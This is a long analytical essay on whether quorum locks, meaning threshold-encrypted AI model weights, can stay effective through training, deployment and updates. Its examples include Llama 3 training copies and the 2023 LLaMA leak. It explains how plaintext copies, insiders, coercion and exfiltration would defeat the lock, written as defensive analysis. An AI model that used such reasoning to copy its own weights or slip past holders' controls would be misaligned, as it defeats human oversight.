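# Whether a quorum lock on AI weights survives training, updates and a single unlock

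## What a quorum lock does, and when the weights are unencrypted

A quorum lock puts an AI model under joint control by encrypting its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and splitting the decryption key among several people or bodies. Each holds one share, and only a set number of them acting together can release the key. Someone who has only the encrypted file cannot run the model, but anyone who has the unencrypted weights and knows the model's architecture (the order and layout of its calculations) can run it.

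Interest in quorum locks comes from a worry that AI could help a leader seize power or stay in office unlawfully. Such a leader has so far needed soldiers and police officers to obey, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this dependence by doing the work of soldiers and police. A quorum lock would make the leader depend on other people's agreement again, because a set number of judges, legislators or allied governments would have to contribute their shares of the key before a model could steer drones or direct police robots.

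The research organisation Forethought makes the most direct proposal of this kind in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It sketches a project in which nine founding countries jointly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The weights would stay encrypted, each founding member would hold a part, and decryption would need the agreement of two thirds of the members, or six of the nine. This is meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has succeeded. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but would count as only one of the nine members in a decision to decrypt the weights. The plan also puts half of the data centres on American soil, so the country the lock is meant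 to restrain would physically control half the machines. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and proposes the lock only "if technically feasible".

Parts of the idea appear elsewhere. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), on secure hardware for enforcing rules on AI computation, lists mandatory encryption of any exported weights as a possible use. The vendor private.me advertises a product that splits stored model files among organisations, for instance a private cloud, a university and a contract research firm, so that two of the three can restore them. Its marketing is not evidence that anyone uses the product. There is no known deployment of a quorum lock on a model's weights, military or civilian.

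### Wrapping and splitting the key

The builder of the lock first generates a data key of 32 random bytes and uses it to encrypt the weights with a standard cipher such as AES-256. The builder then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a second key, the master key, and stores the wrapped data key next to the weights. The builder hands out shares of the master key because replacing it only requires rewrapping a few bytes, whereas replacing the data key would require encrypting the whole file again.

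Zhu, Li and colleagues built a working file format on this pattern in *CryptoTensors* (2025). It encrypts each tensor (a block of weights, usually a matrix) with its own data key, and encrypts all the data keys with one master key. Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, needs 707 data keys, and the extra bookkeeping adds only 178 kilobytes to a file of about 65 gigabytes. Authorised users either receive the whole master key directly or get it from a key server that first checks a policy. A quorum lock instead splits the master key and gives nobody the whole of it.

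The usual tool for splitting is Shamir's secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It rests on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the master key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The builder picks a random slope, say 4, and takes the line

y = 7 + 4x.

The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. The three holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Holders 1 and 3 can combine their numbers to find the key. The line rises by 8 between x = 1 and x = 3, so its slope is 4, and the key is 11 − 4 = 7.

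On their own, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 11 at x = 1. A slope of 4 would make the key 7, a slope of 5 would make it 6, and a slope of 10 would make it 1. If the builder used only positive slopes, holder 1 could still work out that the key is below 11. Real systems rule out even small hints like this by calculating with remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 13, the three shares become 11, 2 and 6. For each of the 13 possible keys from 0 to 12, exactly one slope fits holder 1's share, so the share reveals nothing about the key. A 32-byte key needs far larger numbers, but the method is the same. To require more than two holders, the builder replaces the line with a curve whose formula contains powers of x up to t − 1, where t is the number of holders required. Forethought's six-of-nine threshold would use nine points on a fifth-degree curve.

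To unlock the weights, enough holders send their shares to a machine, which computes the master key, unwraps the data keys and decrypts the weights. In this simple version, a single machine has the entire master key at two points, when someone generates it for splitting and when the shares are combined. Whoever controls that machine can save the 32-byte key and decrypt the weights later without asking the holders. Cryptographers know ways to avoid this. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes a design that lets several parties fine-tune a model jointly under encryption. The parties combine their shares into a common public key for encrypting, and no party ever forms the secret key.

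A voting rule in ordinary software gives weaker protection than splitting the key into shares. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that when a cloud provider's key service holds the master key, decrypting requires permission under the service's access policy rather than knowledge of the key. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can grant that permission with a simple edit. A rule requiring six approvals would be just as weak if one administrator could rewrite it.

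### At rest, in transit and in use

Weights are at rest when they are stored on a disk, in transit when they cross a network, and in use when a processor is calculating with them. Encryption works well for storage and transport because a disk or network can hold or carry a file without reading it. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit. Its list of controls for the weights of deployed models has no separate entry for weights in use.

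A processor needs the unencrypted values of the weights, or plaintext weights, to run a model. Running a model on an input, called inference, consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. With weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4, one such sum is 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7. A cipher like AES turns the 3 and the −2 into random-looking numbers with no arithmetic relation to the originals, so multiplying those by 5 and 4 produces noise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also treat full decryption as a requirement of inference. In June 2025, they judged that homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it, was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed needed for AI inference.

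How long the plaintext stays in memory depends on the software, and keeping it there avoids repeated decryption. The CryptoTensors program decrypts each tensor when it is first read and keeps the result for later use. On Zhu and colleagues' test server, loading a tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds, including 0.055 seconds for decryption. At that rate, decrypting all of Qwen3-32B takes about 11 seconds, which is tolerable at start-up. But a language model passes through its weights again for every word or word fragment it writes, so a program that discarded the plaintext after each pass would spend another 11 seconds decrypting the weights each time. The plaintext would still be exposed during each pass.

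While loading a tensor into PyTorch, a common programming library for AI, the software holds three copies in memory: the encrypted version from the disk, the decrypted version, and a second decrypted version for the program that runs the model. In the same measurements, peak memory use for Qwen3-32B rose from about 65 gigabytes to about 195. A better implementation could reduce this, but an operator (whoever controls the machines on which the model runs) who wants to read the weights may find them in more than one part of the memory.

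Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors to stop someone who has the file but not the keys, so none of this is a fault in it. A quorum lock has to withstand someone who runs the computer where the keys are used. Enclaves, which are areas of memory that the hardware isolates even from the machine's administrator, are meant to provide that protection.

### One model from training to update

In this example, a company (the developer) trains a model with 70 billion weights, and a defence ministry (the operator) then runs the model on its own computers. The table shows the weights at each stage on ordinary hardware, without enclaves.

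| Stage | Where plaintext weights exist | Who controls the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In processor memory throughout, and in checkpoints (saved copies of the model's state) unless the developer encrypts them | Developer |
| Fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's behaviour | In memory again, and in a new finished copy | Developer, or the ministry if it adapts the model itself |
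| Packaging, when the developer encrypts the weights and the holders receive their shares | In the file that the developer started from, until someone deletes it | Developer |
| Delivery | Nowhere on the route | Carrier or network provider |
| Loading | In memory, from the moment the quorum releases the key | Ministry |
| Running | In memory until the ministry shuts the model down | Ministry |
| Updating | At the developer during the new round of fine-tuning, then at the ministry after the next loading | Both in turn |

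The lock does not exist until packaging, so the developer works with unencrypted weights throughout training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a model finished outside an enclave is still unencrypted at this stage, for example in its owner's storage. They describe two remedies. The developer can take a "best-effort" approach, securing the training machines as well as possible and destroying the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or it can train and package the model inside an enclave. They also warn that insecure backups may expose an otherwise well-protected model. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that an owner may want to keep the weights out of its own direct reach from the first stage of training.

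Nobody can directly show key holders that every unencrypted copy of the weights is gone. The holders can watch an engineer erase a disk, but they cannot easily rule out a checkpoint in a backup or on a researcher's test machine, and one surviving copy is enough to run the model without them. For the lock to bind the developer too, the holders have to take part before the first unencrypted copy exists or trust the developer's word about earlier copies.

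After delivery, the danger shifts from the developer to the operator, and companies' usual protections fit this danger poorly. Companies normally encrypt a model to keep outsiders away, or to rent a data centre without trusting its staff. In the coup scenario, the staff answer to the person the lock should restrain, have lawful access to the building, and can present a decryption request as routine maintenance. The holders may approve the first loading in good faith, years before anyone tries to misuse the model.

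An update can restore the quorum's control, but only over the new version. To fine-tune the model again, the developer needs plaintext weights, either from a copy it kept outside the lock or from a new decryption that the quorum approves. The new version can have new data keys and a new master key, which the holders can refuse to release. New keys have no effect on a plaintext copy of the old version that somebody has already made. Whoever has that copy can keep running it or fine-tune it for other purposes. They lose the developer's later improvements, which matters more the faster models improve, but matters little if the old version is already good enough to direct a police force.

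### What a copier needs

The object that the quorum protects is tiny compared with the object that a copier wants. Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, and the memory that Zhu and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B fits that figure. At 2 bytes each, 70 billion weights take up

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes,

against 32 bytes for the key. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second and moves the 140 gigabytes in 112 seconds at full speed, a little under two minutes. Larger models take longer, though not long enough to matter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights; a model with two trillion would occupy 4 terabytes and need about 53 minutes on the same link.

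No known method comes close to breaking AES-256, and splitting the master key among nine governments makes the key much harder to steal. But these measures protect only the encrypted file. Anyone who can read a plaintext copy of the weights can take it with an ordinary file transfer, without the key or any holder's share.

From this follows a precise version of the claim that one authorised decryption removes the check for good. It holds for a given version of a model when three conditions are true of the same person or group:

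1. They can read the plaintext weights, in a file or in a processor's memory.
2. They can carry the weights away from the machine where they found them.
3. They have other machines that will run the model.

Enclaves are meant to stop an attacker from reading the weights, while limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to copy them out. At 1 megabit per second, transferring 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 13 days, long enough for a monitor to notice. The limit doesn't help against an insider who can plug in a drive, since 140 gigabytes fits on a pocket-sized one. Another defence is the FlexHEG idea, in which the hardware itself would enforce a rule that all exported weights be encrypted.

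The need for other machines to run the copied weights looks like the weakest obstacle when the copier is a government with its own data centres, but it could become a real one if the chips would not run unauthorised work. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* also describes using secure hardware to require a current licence before a chip will run computations within a certain range of sizes. Forethought's plan includes a cruder control, kill switches for the project's data centres that the leadership of every founding member would have access to. The switches work only at the project's own sites, so a member with other suitable computers could move a plaintext copy to them.

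The copier has one advantage, which is needing all three conditions to be true only once. The defenders therefore have to keep at least one condition false every time the weights are loaded, on every machine and for every plaintext copy, including copies the developer made before the lock existed.

### Two meanings of a "per-use key"

A natural response is to ask the key holders to approve every use. This can mean either of two arrangements, which differ in what the operator has after they approve.

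In the simpler one, session key release, the holders provide the decryption key each time the operator loads the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest something close to this for particularly risky models: the owner keeps the key service offline, connects it only when the inference service has to decrypt the weights, and logs each decryption. The holders can refuse after a restart, when a new version arrives, or when the log contains a request that nobody can explain. But they have no control over what the machine does between loads. If the three conditions hold, a copier needs only the first session, and withholding the key later does not stop them from using the copy.

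An operator can also avoid asking the holders for approval again, without copying anything, by leaving the model running. The unencrypted weights stay in memory for as long as the session lasts, and the holders approved only the loading, not each order the model later receives. A time limit on the session would help only if the operator could not remove it.

Per-use participation is more demanding because the key holders must take part in each computation as well as in unlocking the model. The operator then never has everything needed to continue alone. This requires homomorphic encryption or secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. *HE-OFT* describes a scheme in which any t of N participants can decrypt a result, but t − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The encrypted calculation can also need the participants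 while it is running, because the scheme permits a limited number of multiplications before the encrypted data must be refreshed, and the collective form of that refresh requires a share from every participant.

This dependence is a problem for an army or a police force, because absent holders block decryption just as holders who refuse do. The HE-OFT implementation sets t equal to N, so a single participant who loses a network connection can stop everyone from reading a result. A lower threshold tolerates absences, but it also means a would-be usurper has to win over fewer people. What the holders decrypt matters as much as the threshold. If they decrypt only the model's answers, the operator needs them again for the next question. If they agree to decrypt the weights, the operator has an unencrypted copy, and the lock offers no more protection than session key release did.

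## Training and fine-tuning: the developer's own copies of Llama 3

A developer works with a model's unencrypted weights for months before packaging the model under a quorum lock. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its language model Llama 3, is detailed enough to trace where such weights go. The largest version has 405 billion weights. Meta published the finished weights for anyone to download, so it had less reason than most developers to guard its working copies, and the developer of a dangerous model would presumably be stricter. But a stricter developer would still have to calculate with the weights, save them and test them, and these steps create copies.

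### Every training step reads and rewrites the weights

Training repeats three operations. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and predicts what comes next. The software then calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction error. Finally, in the update, the software shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

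The small sum from the previous section, 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7, shows how this works. Suppose the right answer was 10, so the forward pass is off by 7 − 10 = −3. If training minimises half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input: −3 × 5 = −15 for the first weight and −3 × 4 = −12 for the second. The software subtracts a small fraction of the gradient, say a hundredth, so 3 becomes 3.15 and −2 becomes −1.88. The new sum is

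3.15 × 5 − 1.88 × 4 = 8.23,

which is closer to 10. Each operation needed the real values of the weights, and the update replaced them with new ones. Meta planned its schedule for Llama 3 405B over 1,200,000 such steps.

No single processor can hold a model of this size. Meta used up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, with 80 gigabytes of memory each and eight to a server. For most of the run it spread the model over groups of 128 GPUs, and 128 such groups worked on different text at the same time. By the end of a forward pass, the members of each group held a complete set of weights between them, about 6.3 gigabytes per GPU. The cluster's memory therefore contained roughly 128 complete sets at once. Meta split the model for capacity and speed, and the split gave no protection against Meta itself, which controlled every machine. (Training in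 which no participant controls a complete set is a separate design.)

### Checkpoints and restarts

At 2 bytes per weight, the weights alone take up

405,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes.

To resume training, a checkpoint also has to include the state of the optimizer, the program that updates the weights. Meta used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. At the usual 4 bytes per average, these add 3,240 gigabytes and bring the checkpoint to 4,050 gigabytes, five times the size of the weights. Someone who only wants to run the model can discard the averages and take just the 810 gigabytes of weights.

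Meta saved checkpoints for recovery and debugging, and wanted to save them often because a crash wipes out all work since the last one. Each GPU wrote its own part, between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes, to a shared storage system of 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers. The system could sustain writes of 2 terabytes per second, so a full checkpoint would take about two seconds to write at that rate. It could have held about 59,000 full checkpoints if it stored nothing else.

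In a 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions to training, or about one every 2.8 hours. Maintenance and changes by the operators accounted for 47. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because all the GPUs work in step, one failure could force the whole job to restart, with every GPU reading its part of the last checkpoint back into memory. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

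Larger clusters fail more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's experience at about six times the scale of Llama 3. They expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Restarting everything takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They therefore train 10 to 20 complete replicas of the model side by side, in different data centre buildings. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and after the repair that replica copies the current state directly from a healthy one. In an experiment with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

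The new design still writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps. At about 20 seconds per step, that is one every 33 minutes, or about 2,300 over 54 days. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, these checkpoints would occupy 9.4 petabytes, about 4% of the storage Meta had in 2024. A developer with that much storage would have little need to delete old checkpoints to free space.

These failure rates also rule out extending a quorum lock to training by encrypting every checkpoint and asking the key holders to approve each restart. Llama 3 would have needed their approval eight or nine times a day, and a run on 100,000 GPUs would need it 80 times a day, at all hours. No committee of judges or governments could review that many requests carefully. In practice the training machines would keep the key, so the encryption would stop someone who steals a disk but not the developer who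 runs the machines.

### Copies outside the training run

Fine-tuning creates many more versions of a model. Meta averaged several late checkpoints to make the Llama 3 base model, then put it through six rounds of further training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model to score answers, fine-tuned the language model on selected examples, then adjusted it towards answers that human raters preferred. With just one run per stage, six rounds would produce 12 runnable language models, plus six reward models built on the same base. Meta made more, because it averaged models from experiments with different data or settings.

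Meta also used unfinished versions of the model. After each round, it deployed several models so that raters could compare answers from two of them. It had its best checkpoints write between 10 and 30 answers to a question, then used the reward model to pick one for the next round of training. Both jobs need servers with the weights in memory, which can be different machines from the ones that trained the model.

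Engineers sometimes have to inspect the values of individual weights. Salpekar and colleagues describe searching for silent data corruption, in which a faulty machine returns wrong results without an error message. In one case, they found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped in value, and they used the position of those weights to identify the faulty machine. Such investigations took between several hours and several days.

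The copies fall into six groups:

| Where a readable copy arises | Why it exists | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | Every training step uses it | When the job ends |
| Checkpoints | Recovery and debugging | When someone deletes them |
| Backups | Insurance against lost storage | When the backup expires, if it does |
| Evaluation servers | Testing, and collecting answers for further training | When someone shuts the server down and clears its disk |
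| Fine-tuning jobs | Each new version starts from a complete older one | When someone deletes the old and new versions |
| Compressed versions | Cheaper running; at 1 byte per weight, Llama 3 405B shrinks to 405 gigabytes | When someone deletes them |

Compression usually reduces a model's quality somewhat, but the compressed model still runs and is easier to steal. Adding a lock at packaging creates an encrypted copy but leaves all the existing copies readable.

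### Destroying the plaintext after packaging

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies, and the easier one is to harden the training servers and then destroy the plaintext. They accept that any remaining plaintext copy may be easier to steal than the locked one. The remedy also gives the developer a motive to cheat, or at least to delay, because a company in Meta's position would have had to ask the quorum's permission before each round of fine-tuning after packaging, while its competitors could fine-tune without asking anyone.

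It is harder to say whether the key holders could check the destruction. A partial solution is a proof of secure erasure, a protocol that the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed in 2010 for small embedded devices. The checker sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. The device must then return a checksum that it can compute only if it has stored all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device with no hidden memory and no outside help has to overwrite whatever was there before.

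Filling all 240 petabytes of Meta's storage with random data would take about 33 hours at 2 terabytes per second, so the size of a training cluster doesn't prevent a wipe. But the wipe would also erase the training data and every other model in the system. If the developer first moves those elsewhere, the key holders must inspect a second storage system. The wipe may also be incomplete, because Meta used solid-state drives, which keep spare memory cells that ordinary writing may not reach.

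More fundamentally, the proof covers only the devices that the developer presents. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up about 1/300,000 of that storage system and fit on a single drive, which could be anywhere. Inspectors could improve their odds by keeping an inventory of every storage device from the first day of training and recording each large read of a checkpoint. They would then have to rely on the inventory being complete and the developer having no way to edit the records.

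Another approach is to encrypt every checkpoint from the start and later destroy the key, which makes all the encrypted copies useless at once, including forgotten backups. But the inspectors need to know that nobody kept a copy of the key, and a key is far easier to hide than the weights. The method is convincing only if the key never left hardware that the developer can't read. The weights need the same protection, because they pass through memory in readable form at every training step.

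### Training inside an enclave

The other remedy Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest is to carry out training, fine-tuning and packaging inside an enclave. They suggest it for models that need one of the top two of the five security levels defined by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Those two levels address attacks by states and other highly capable institutions. The suggestion is brief because Pattern Labs and Anthropic were writing about running models and left the design of enclave training to others.

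Most of the extra time goes to communication. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange gradients, and when they use enclaves, the sending chip has to encrypt each message and the receiving chip has to decrypt and check it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured the effect on four GPUs that each held a full copy of the model. Training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019.

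They traced much of the delay to the training software sending gradients in many small batches. This normally saves time because communication can overlap with calculation, but every batch adds encryption overhead. The gradients also travel around a ring of GPUs, so the number of encrypted hops grows with the number of GPUs. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

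Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a far smaller slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They trained two models of 41 and about 43 billion weights on a server with eight B200 GPUs, connected by links with built-in encryption. Training was 10 to 13% slower with the protection switched on. Both work at Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be useful, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine with the same disks. They assumed the enclave was secure and measured only the slowdown. The two studies used different models, software and settings, so no single difference clearly explains the gap between their results.

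With a 10 to 13% slowdown, training that took Meta 54 days would take about 60. If it took 3.03 times as long, it would last 164 days, and few companies in a race would accept that voluntarily.

Neither figure can safely be applied to a large run. Asad and Grunseid used one server, whereas 16,384 GPUs at eight per server fill 2,048 servers. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. They also left out the time an enclave needs to start and prove which code it is running, which could matter when some part of the cluster fails every 18 minutes. There is no well-known example of a frontier-scale training run inside enclaves.

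Newer hardware can protect more chips together. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across a full rack of its Vera Rubin system, and VentureBeat describes it as the first to cover 72 GPUs, their 36 processors and the links between them. A cluster as large as Llama 3's would still need 228 such racks, with protected connections among them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field should work on. The respondents ranked deploying confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The rankings suggest that specialists take enclaves seriously but think they still need work.

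The training program may be a bigger problem than speed. An enclave keeps administrators out of the memory, but the program inside has to read the weights, and the developer normally writes that program. A few added lines of code could save an unencrypted copy to an outside disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's requirement that the code inside be fixed in advance, audited and signed. For a quorum lock, the auditors would have to answer to the key holders and examine every later change to the code.

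Training code and settings change often. During the Llama 3 run, Meta altered the mix of training data several times, doubled the batch size twice and turned on extra monitoring by changing the configuration mid-run. An audited program could accept some of these changes as ordinary settings, but others would need a new audit while thousands of GPUs sat idle. Debugging would be harder too. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools are disabled in protected mode so that they can't reveal what is in memory. An engineer looking for 32 corrupted weights among 2 trillion would need new tools that locate a fault without displaying the weights around it.

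Fine-tuning would be a smaller first step. Meta fine-tuned its largest models for 8,500 to 9,000 steps at a time, a tiny fraction of the pre-training schedule, and fine-tuning can run on far fewer machines. If a developer did all its fine-tuning inside enclaves, its staff might never have a readable copy of the version that steers drones. But they would still have the base model, and with suitable data they could fine-tune it again for the same purpose.

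### When a small group of insiders is an acceptable risk

Until enclave training is practical, a developer mostly has to protect plaintext weights by controlling which people and programs can reach them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is the most detailed public standard for this. It contains 262 security controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST, against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the standard to stop organised criminals and insiders, and expects a developer could implement it in stages within 6 to 12 months.

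Two common controls make the weights harder to steal. Two-person approval prevents any employee from opening or exporting the weights alone, so a thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague. A limit on outgoing data slows the transfer. At 1 megabit per second, as in the earlier example, sending out Llama 3's 810 gigabytes would take 75 days. Anthropic listed both controls when it tightened the protection of its models in May 2025.

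In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She estimated informally that most leading laboratories had nearly finished RAND's second level or were working towards the third, and that some were well below that. She also warned that government methods would not transfer easily, because security clearances take too long for the industry and strict separation of knowledge between teams would slow research too much.

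Limits on outgoing data work only at the edge of the protected network. Inside it, training depends on moving the weights quickly. Meta's 2024 storage system could have stored an extra copy of Llama 3 405B in under half a second. In the newer design, each recovering replica fetches a complete copy of the model's state from another replica, possibly dozens of times a day. A monitor that flagged every bulk transfer of weights would go off constantly, so it has to distinguish a replica rejoining the run from a machine imitating one.

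A developer could reasonably reply that no arrangement removes every insider, and that a small, closely watched group is a tolerable risk. The company can vet the group's members, record what they do and prosecute anyone who steals the weights. A thief would still need a data centre to run a large model, and would have no army or police force to use it in. Most of the danger in the coup scenario comes later, when a government has the model on its own machines. On this view, enclave training would slow the developer down to guard against a few people who could achieve little alone.

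I find this persuasive for theft by employees, because theft is what the controls are built to catch.

The argument fails when the developer is the party that the lock should restrain. Two-person approval then requires only two of the developer's own employees, and the administrator who sets the limit on outgoing data can raise it if told to. A chief executive who wants an unlocked copy can order a routine export of a checkpoint rather than steal one, and the export will be recorded as an authorised transfer.

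It also fails when someone can coerce the developer. A head of government could threaten the company's licences or contracts, or send officials with a legal order, and demand a checkpoint from before the lock existed. The 262 controls were not designed to determine whether the company should obey. Forethought's nine-country project would face a similar problem. If it trained in its American data centres without enclaves, the US government could obtain the plaintext weights before the other eight members received their shares of the key.

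In these cases, the only remaining safeguard is that engineers may refuse to help or may warn the public. Their refusal can be an obstacle, since somebody has to find the right checkpoint and get it running. But the key holders have no say, and the developer can replace the few employees who do.

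## The 2023 LLaMA leak: what one unencrypted copy allows

In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked to the public, a week after Meta began offering them to selected researchers. The model is now obsolete, but its history is still useful for judging a quorum lock because it shows what happened to unencrypted weights after their developer lost control of them.

### From release to leak in a week

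Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) presented LLaMA as a model for researchers who lacked large computing resources. Applicants had to accept a noncommercial research licence, and Meta approved them case by case. Those it approved received the weights themselves. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, the largest takes up 130 gigabytes, close to the 140 gigabytes of the defence ministry's model in the earlier example.

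On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to download LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add it to LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first of a major technology company's proprietary AI model to the public.

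Meta gave approved researchers unencrypted copies of the weights and relied on a licence to keep them private. Many of these researchers presumably had a machine that could run the model, and any one of them could leak it by breaking the agreement. The leak is therefore evidence of what follows if a quorum lock or an enclave fails, but not of how well either would resist an attack.

### Takedowns against a file that anyone can copy

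Meta began sending takedown requests within days. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository with a script that downloaded LLaMA from elsewhere. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its forks, 403 repositories in total.

These requests worked against companies that could be contacted and had a reason to comply, but they could not remove copies already on private computers. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) complained that the full model was available to anyone in the world without monitoring, and that bad actors would always have access to it.

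Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaked files carried an identifier for the person who had shared them. If so, Meta could have punished that person, but the torrent would have kept working. Unlike a stolen rifle, which leaves a gap in the armoury and can be recovered by police, a copied file leaves the original in place, runs exactly as well, and can itself be copied any number of times.

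A private copy would be even harder to deal with. Meta at least knew that LLaMA was circulating and where some of the copies were. If an official secretly copied a locked model onto a government computer, the key holders might not learn of it until the model was running. They could then ask a court to order its deletion, but in the coup scenario the people who would enforce the order answer to the person who has the copy.

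### Four weeks of new uses

LLaMA's new users could soon run it without the expensive hardware that Meta had used. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running the model on ordinary computers. It could store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, which shrank the smallest LLaMA from about 14 gigabytes to 4. The next day, eight days after the leak, the software developer Willison (2023) ran it on his MacBook. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* reports that by 14 March it was running on an older Pixel 5 phone, at about a second per word or word fragment.

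Changing the model's behaviour was also cheap. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) described in *Alpaca* how they fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $600. Alpaca followed instructions, whereas the original model mostly continued whatever text it received. In the researchers' preliminary tests, Alpaca behaved much like one of OpenAI's commercial models. On 30 March, another group, LMSYS, released Vicuna, a chatbot based on the 13-billion-weight LLaMA. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS put the training cost at around $300 and the quality at over 90% of ChatGPT's, on a test it called "fun and non-scientific".

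Neither project needed the leak, since Meta was already giving researchers access, but both show what it costs to modify an existing model. Stanford CRFM (2023), the centre behind Alpaca, named getting a strong base model as one of two obstacles to doing such work on an academic budget, and LLaMA removed that obstacle. Someone who obtains a finished model avoids the cost of training it and pays only for the changes they want. Not all of those changes were benign. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, discussed the leak in an analysis of far-right chatbots.

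Stanford later switched off Alpaca's public demonstration, partly because of hosting costs. It could do so because the demonstration ran on machines it controlled. Meta could not switch off copies of LLaMA in the same way, and a quorum could not switch off a copied model. Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that people who hold a model's weights can keep running it after the developer withdraws it.

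This independence also has good uses. Shivam describes how Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Commercial AI services could not tell the investigators from the attackers and blocked part of the work, so Hugging Face reportedly ran GLM 5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. No outside company could refuse those requests, and none could refuse the requests of a head of government who had a plaintext copy of a police model.

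### What new keys can and cannot repair

Key holders who discover a breach would want to change the keys and replace anyone who may have taken a bribe. How much this helps depends on what the intruder has obtained.

| What the intruder has | What the quorum can do | What the intruder can still open |
|---|---|---|
| One share of the master key, where the lock needs at least two | Issue new shares and destroy the old ones | Nothing |
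| The master key | Choose a new master key and rewrap the data keys | Any encrypted copy saved earlier together with its old wrapped keys |
| The data keys | Encrypt the whole file again under new data keys | Any encrypted copy saved earlier |
| The plaintext weights | Protect later versions | This version, without any key |

The small lock from the first section shows how new shares can protect the key after an old one leaks. Any two of three holders could recover the key, 7, from points on the line y = 7 + 4x, and holder 1's share was 11. If that share leaks, the builder can draw a new line through the same key, say y = 7 + 9x, and hand out the shares 16, 25 and 34. An intruder who combines the old 11 with holder 2's new 25 gets a slope of 14 and a key of 11 − 14 = −3, which is wrong. But the old 11 and holder 2's old 15 still produce 7, so holders 2 and 3 have to delete their old shares.

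Replacing the keys or their holders protects only files that the intruder has not yet copied. A thief who copied the encrypted file last year and steals last year's keys today can open it, even if the quorum has since replaced them. A plaintext copy needs no key. If Meta had encrypted LLaMA on 4 March and split the key among nine governments, it would have protected its own stored files and any later downloads from Meta, but people who had already downloaded the torrent could still have used their copies.

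### Restrictions trained into the model

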